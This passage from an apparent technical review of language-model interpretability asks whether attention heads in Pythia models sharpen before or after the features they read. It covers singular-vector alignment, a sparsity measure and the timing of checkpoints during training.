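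Researchers agree less about the remaining 98 per cent. Stecher and colleagues describe it mainly as an adjustment of directions around existing features. The crosscoder studies found new features throughout training, including some that affect grammar after accuracy has levelled off. The cutoff for rare features probably explains much of the difference, because broad features can be in place by step 1,000 while narrower ones are still forming.

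There is also a smaller conflict between two results for Pythia 6.9B. The probe could read grammatical number almost perfectly at step 512, but most of the crosscoder's new features began around step 1,000. The probe used the last hidden state and the crosscoder used a middle layer, which may account for some of the gap. A probe is also trained to detect a chosen distinction, while crosscoder training favours directions that help reconstruct many activations, so a crosscoder could miss a direction that is reliable but small. Information may therefore be available to the rest of the network before a crosscoder shows a feature for it.

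## Do heads sharpen before, with or after the features they read?

A head gives a token a high score when the residual vectors at two positions contain feature directions that its QK matrix matches. These features could form first and go unused until a head learns to match them, or the features and the head could develop together. A head can also sharpen first, because its output can become a feature that a later head reads. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked both attention concentration and feature directions for the same heads, so the order has to be inferred from separate studies. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) come closest to a theory in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained features and a head together in a toy model, then tested a prediction in Pythia 160M.

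### The directions a head compares

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of directions. For a QK matrix, each pair has a query direction *u*ₖ, a key direction *v*ₖ and a strength σₖ, called the singular value. The query directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions. If *r* is the residual vector at the querying position and *s* the vector at another position, the score, leaving aside constant scaling and the adjustment for position, is:

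score = (r · u₁)σ₁(v₁ · s) + (r · u₂)σ₂(v₂ · s) + …

A term is large only if the querying token has a large component along *u*ₖ and the other token has a large component along *v*ₖ. For example, *u*₁ might represent "a recipient comes next" and *v*₁ "a name that has appeared before". A head in Pythia 160M has 64 dimensions, so each score has at most 64 nonzero terms.

If singular vectors line up with features, researchers can find a head's features from its weights. But there is no obvious reason why they should line up. Singular vectors have to be perpendicular to each other, while a model usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so its features can't all be perpendicular.

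### Features and a head in one toy model

In the basic version of the toy model, 20 features share a 10-dimensional space. Each input contains a random selection of features with random strengths, and the model adds their directions to form a token's vector. The model must then recover the feature strengths from this vector, which is harder when features overlap. Its single attention head must also reproduce a given attention pattern, such as attending to tokens with feature B when the querying token has feature A. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

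Without the head, the features formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. When the head had to match A with B, its first query direction lined up with A and its first key direction with B, and only one singular value was large. A and B also became perpendicular to all the other features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, each pair lined up with its own singular vectors. When a head had to match more pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared one singular vector, so the head could confuse them.

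A theorem explains the result for a single pair. Let *x* be the query feature and *y* the key feature. In its informal version, the theorem says that if the head should give a score of 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, training leaves it with one pair of singular vectors:

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y

Here Σ_X and Σ_Y measure how strongly the query and key features are concentrated in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse turns a singular vector away from crowded directions, so the head responds less to other features. Suppose there are two dimensions, the first four times as crowded as the second, and *x* points equally along both. The singular vector then leans towards the second dimension, and its cosine similarity with *x* is 0.86. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vector aligns exactly with *x*.

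The formal theorem is narrower than this version. It assumes a target head already built from the adjusted vectors Σ_X⁻¹*x* and Σ_Y⁻¹*y*, and shows that training recovers that head. It also assumes fixed features and describes only the end of training, so it can't show whether heads or features develop first.

A second theorem covers roughly even features, but only if their deviation from evenness is below 0.5. Franco and colleagues measured deviations of 10 to 55 for sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2. When they froze uneven features in the toy model and trained only the head, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 even near the top of that range. This average is high partly because they took each feature's best match among ten singular vectors. In ten dimensions, even a random direction would have a best match of about 0.6.

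### Which moves first in the toy model

To track the order of events, they trained a model for 10,000 steps with 20 features and four pairs of decreasing importance. The first query direction reached its final position around step 1,500, while the feature it matched hardly moved. The second query direction kept shifting until about step 4,000, and its feature moved abruptly only after that. The remaining pairs followed the same pattern.

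A third theorem may explain why the second feature moved. If a first pair has lined up and training penalizes overlap, it is optimal for the next features to become perpendicular to the first. They can do this without harming attention if the head's singular vectors are also perpendicular. In this run, the head moved to match an existing feature in the first pair, but in the second pair the feature made its largest move after the head had moved.

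The order probably doesn't carry over to language models. The toy head learns directly from the correct attention pattern, and its features have their own training signal from the first step. A head in a language model learns only through errors in the predicted token. The same kind of indirect learning is why the output mapping starts to improve before attention does in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues.

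Heads in the toy model also lined up sooner with features that occurred more often, and failed to line up reliably with features present in fewer than about 4 per cent of tokens. In a language model, whether heads sharpen before, with or after the features they read may therefore depend on how common those features are.

### Measuring how many terms make up a score

Researchers can't observe the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors line up with features, and only a few of the features a head responds to are present, a few terms should supply most of the score.

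Since the softmax depends on differences between scores, they first subtract the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token. They call the result relative attention and split it into singular-vector terms. If *v*ₖ now stands for the size of term *k*, sparsity is:

S(v) = (average of |vₖ|)² / (average of vₖ²)

When one of 64 terms is 1 and the rest are 0, the average size and the average square are both 1/64, so S(v) is 1/64, or about 0.016. When all 64 terms are equal, S(v) is 1. A lower value therefore means a sparser score, and multiplying S(v) by 64 gives an effective number of terms.

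An untrained head would start with S(v) below 1, because each term is a product of two projections and products of random numbers are uneven in size. If both projections follow a bell curve, S(v) starts at about (2/π)², or 0.41, which is the right baseline for judging how much training has changed a head.

In Pythia 160M, S(v) fell during training, and the curve resembled the one from the toy model with a single relevant pair of features. In a control that rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, S(v) did not fall, so a few large singular values can't explain the drop. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values.

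The control shows that token vectors line up with particular singular vectors, but not that those singular vectors represent features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some may instead reflect directions common to many tokens. Subtracting the average removes what the keys have in common but leaves the query unchanged.

They also counted the fewest terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention. One to four were usually enough in Pythia, and the number declined with training. This count can make a score look sparser than it is, because positive and negative terms cancel. For example, terms of 5, 3 and −4 add up to 4, which the first term alone exceeds, so the count is 1 even though the effective number of terms is 2.9. By a rough calculation, the two or three largest of 64 random terms would often be enough, so the decline is better evidence than the low count.

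The Pythia test used a single prompt, in which Simon and Andrew are at work and Simon decides to give a basketball to someone, so the correct next word is "Andrew". The results are averages over 12 heads that Tigges and colleagues had already identified as important for this task. Each head was measured on one chosen pair of tokens, and some became much less sparse than others. In a test of GPT-2 with 128 prompts, most heads also needed few terms, but they were measured only at the end of training.

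The curve is too coarse to show when the change happened. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and Franco and colleagues smoothed the results over a window of eight checkpoints, so a jump within a single interval would look like a gradual change over several thousand steps.

### Sparse scores and concentrated attention

A score made up of few terms doesn't necessarily produce concentrated attention. The table shows three cases for a row of 64 tokens in which all but one have a score of zero.

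| Terms in the remaining token's score | Score | S(v) | Weight on that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term of 8 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| 64 terms of 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| One term of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.03 |

The first two rows have equally concentrated attention, although one score uses a single term and the other uses all 64. The first and third have equally sparse scores, but attention in the third is almost uniform.

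Attention sharpness and S(v) can also change independently during training. If a head's QK matrix grows without changing direction, attention sharpens but S(v) stays the same, because every term in the score grows by the same factor. If a score shifts from many terms to one without changing its total, S(v) falls but the attention weights stay the same. The fall in S(v) in these heads is therefore not evidence that their attention became more concentrated.

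A fall in S(v) doesn't show whether the head or the features changed first. S(v) depends on both the head's weights and the token vectors, so it falls whether the singular vectors turn towards the features or the features turn towards them.

### How to compare two developments fairly

A fair comparison of timing needs the same checkpoints and the same text for both measurements. It also needs a common scale, since an attention weight and the length of a feature's direction have different units. One solution is to express each measurement *m* as a share of its total change:

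progress at step t = [m(t) − m(0)] / [m(end) − m(0)]

The comparison should use the training step at which each measurement reaches 0.5. The starting value has to be measured on the untrained model, which already has some apparent features.

Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of the choice of measure. Suppose a head attends to one of 64 tokens, and that token's lead in score rises steadily from 0 to 12 points over 12,000 steps. The lead completes half its change at step 6,000, but the token's attention weight does so at about step 4,200 and the row's entropy at about step 4,800. Similarly, a probe for a feature can reach its maximum accuracy while the direction it reads is still growing. Reporting several measures for both the head and the feature would show whether the order in which they develop depends on the measures chosen.

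Some measurements also rise and then fall. In the 410M model in *Copying Before Suppression*, the selected head was about 250 per cent "complete" at step 3,000 if progress is measured from even attention to the final value, because its attention to the target later dropped by half. For such a head, the step at which attention first reaches half of its peak is more informative.

Saved checkpoints give only a range of steps for each half-complete date. If a head passes the halfway point between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and a feature does so between steps 1,000 and 3,000, either could have come first.

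Several training runs would show whether the order is consistent. Each head should be compared with its features within the same run, because whole runs can be early or late. For example, small Pythia models go through a period when they give the repeated name a higher probability than the other name in sentences about two people. Their accuracy on these sentences was lowest at step 2,000 in the official 160M run and at step 2,850 in a separately trained one, though the official checkpoints are too far apart to date the low point exactly. If the order were random, ten runs would all agree only about one time in 500.

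Knowing when a head sharpened and when the feature it reads formed isn't enough to tell whether the lack of that feature had kept the head from sharpening earlier. To test this, researchers can combine the head's query and key weights from an early checkpoint with the residual vectors from a later one, and vice versa. The table applies this test to the head from *Copying Before Suppression* in Pythia 160M. The entries show the head's attention to the repeated name. No measurements have been published for the two cases that mix checkpoints.

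| | Vectors from step 2,000 | Vectors from step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Head weights from step 2,000 | 0.009 | unknown |
| Head weights from step 3,000 | unknown | 0.849 |

If the head found the name using the newer weights and the older vectors, the features were already there and the head had not yet learned to use them. If it found the name using the older weights and the newer vectors, the features had been missing. If neither combination worked, both the weights and the vectors had to change.

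Both mixed cases would fail if the whole representation and the head had rotated together between the two checkpoints, even though neither had learned anything new. Using neighbouring checkpoints reduces this problem. Researchers could also estimate the rotation on other text and undo it before combining the checkpoints.

### What the Pythia 160M results suggest

The published trace of the name-suppressing head and Stecher and colleagues' published record of 51 persistent features both describe Pythia 160M, so they can be placed on one timeline, although they come from different texts and mostly different checkpoints. The numbers of features at steps 0 and 10,000 are calculated from the percentages that Stecher and colleagues report for stricter definitions of persistence.

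| Step | Persistent features | Head's attention to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 51 already weakly active | not measured |
| 1,000 | 37 present, with directions nearly unrelated to their final ones | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | not measured | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | not measured | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | not measured | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | at least 43 present, with directions still changing | not measured |
| 143,000 | directions reach their final state | 0.93 |

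By step 1,000, 73 per cent of the features were present, but this includes 20 that were already weakly active at the starting point. Without those, 17 of the remaining 31 had appeared, or 55 per cent. The baseline is uncertain because Stecher and colleagues give it as 39 per cent in one table and about 35 per cent in the text, and use a looser threshold for weak activity.

By either count, more than half of the features were present by step 1,000. The head's attention passed its halfway point between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Taken at face value, this puts the features first by at least 1,000 steps.

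However, nobody has shown that the head reads any of these features. A feature for a repeated name could easily be too rare to pass the cutoff that Stecher and colleagues used. The features the head does use might have formed at any point before its attention jumped, or during the jump. There is no autoencoder between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so even the six persistent features that first appeared at step 10,000 could have formed before or after the head changed.

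The order also depends on what counts as a finished feature. Many broad features were active on roughly the right tokens before the head sharpened, but their directions kept moving long afterwards. The order depends on how the head is measured too, because its attention was more than half complete by step 3,000, while the effect of its output passed the halfway point only between steps 3,000 and 5,000.

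Franco and colleagues could help close this gap, because their 12 heads include this one, measured on the same pair of positions. They could use its largest singular-vector terms to choose which directions to look for in earlier checkpoints. So far they have plotted the head's decomposition only at the start and end of training, and their curve over time averages all 12 heads.

### Putting a finished head into an early model

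*Copying Before Suppression* put the finished head's weights into an early model. This experiment comes close to one of the missing combinations, because the head computed its own queries and keys from the early model's vectors.

In Pythia 160M at step 2,000, this closed 35 per cent of the gap in average preference for the correct name between the early and finished models. It closed 68 per cent in the 410M model at step 2,000 and 40 per cent in the 1B model at step 1,000. Copying the weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed between −5 and 11 per cent.

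So a finished head could use the early model's vectors, which suggests that some of the features it needed already existed before its own attention sharpened. That is surprising if most directions were still far from their final ones. The directions relevant to names may have settled sooner than others, or many directions may have changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The second possibility wouldn't explain the 1B result.

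The gain might also have come without sharp attention. Copying the whole head also copies its value and output matrices, which lower the score of a name the head attends to. A head that attended evenly to every token would still attend to the repeated name twice and the other name once, so it could lower the repeated name's score more. Copying only the query and key matrices and then measuring the head's attention would distinguish between the two explanations.

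The researchers also fitted a linear classifier to the vectors at the second mention at step 2,000, and it could tell repeated names from new ones. This doesn't establish that the feature came first, because they tested the classifier on the same examples they had used to fit it. The vectors have 768 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to separate several hundred examples even with random labels. A test on names not used in the fitting would be much more informative. Subtracting the direction the classifier found made the early model worse at choosing the correct name, so that direction didn't cause the early errors.

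In the finished 160M model, the head's attention depends on information about repetition from early layers. Replacing the first feed-forward layer's output with its output from a sentence without the repetition reduced attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68. None of this effect travelled directly from that layer to the head, so components in between must pass the information on.

Some of those components may be other heads. In the standard account of induction, for example, the previous-token head sharpens before the feature exists, and the induction head can sharpen only afterwards. Comparing average dates for all heads and all features would mix these cases.

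### The nearest thing to a joint study

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* comes closest to following both the heads and the features they read in one model. It tracks how Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". The researchers looked for the heads that carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the phrase, and for the neurons (single units in a feed-forward layer) that provide it at the subject.

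None of the models reached 2 per cent accuracy by step 512. At step 2,000, median accuracy was 96.9 per cent across the 410M runs, and the 1B model reached 99 per cent. The researchers then found the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activity with its average had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in the group's activity from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number had to move the preference at least halfway towards the other verb.

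This group generally shrank after the model had learned agreement, then levelled off around the middle of training. In Pythia 1B, it had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 had been in the group at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end of training.

In Pythia 1B, two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a different one did so later. A core of neurons remained important throughout, but their signal came to reach the verb through a different head.

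That doesn't show whether the neurons or the heads developed first. Both were already in use at step 2,000, and accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% within the two preceding checkpoint intervals. The study also measures how much each head affects the answer, which can change while the head's attention stays equally concentrated. The neuron counts don't show when features formed either, because many neurons can write to one direction. The number of neurons in the group could have halved while the feature for grammatical number stayed the same.
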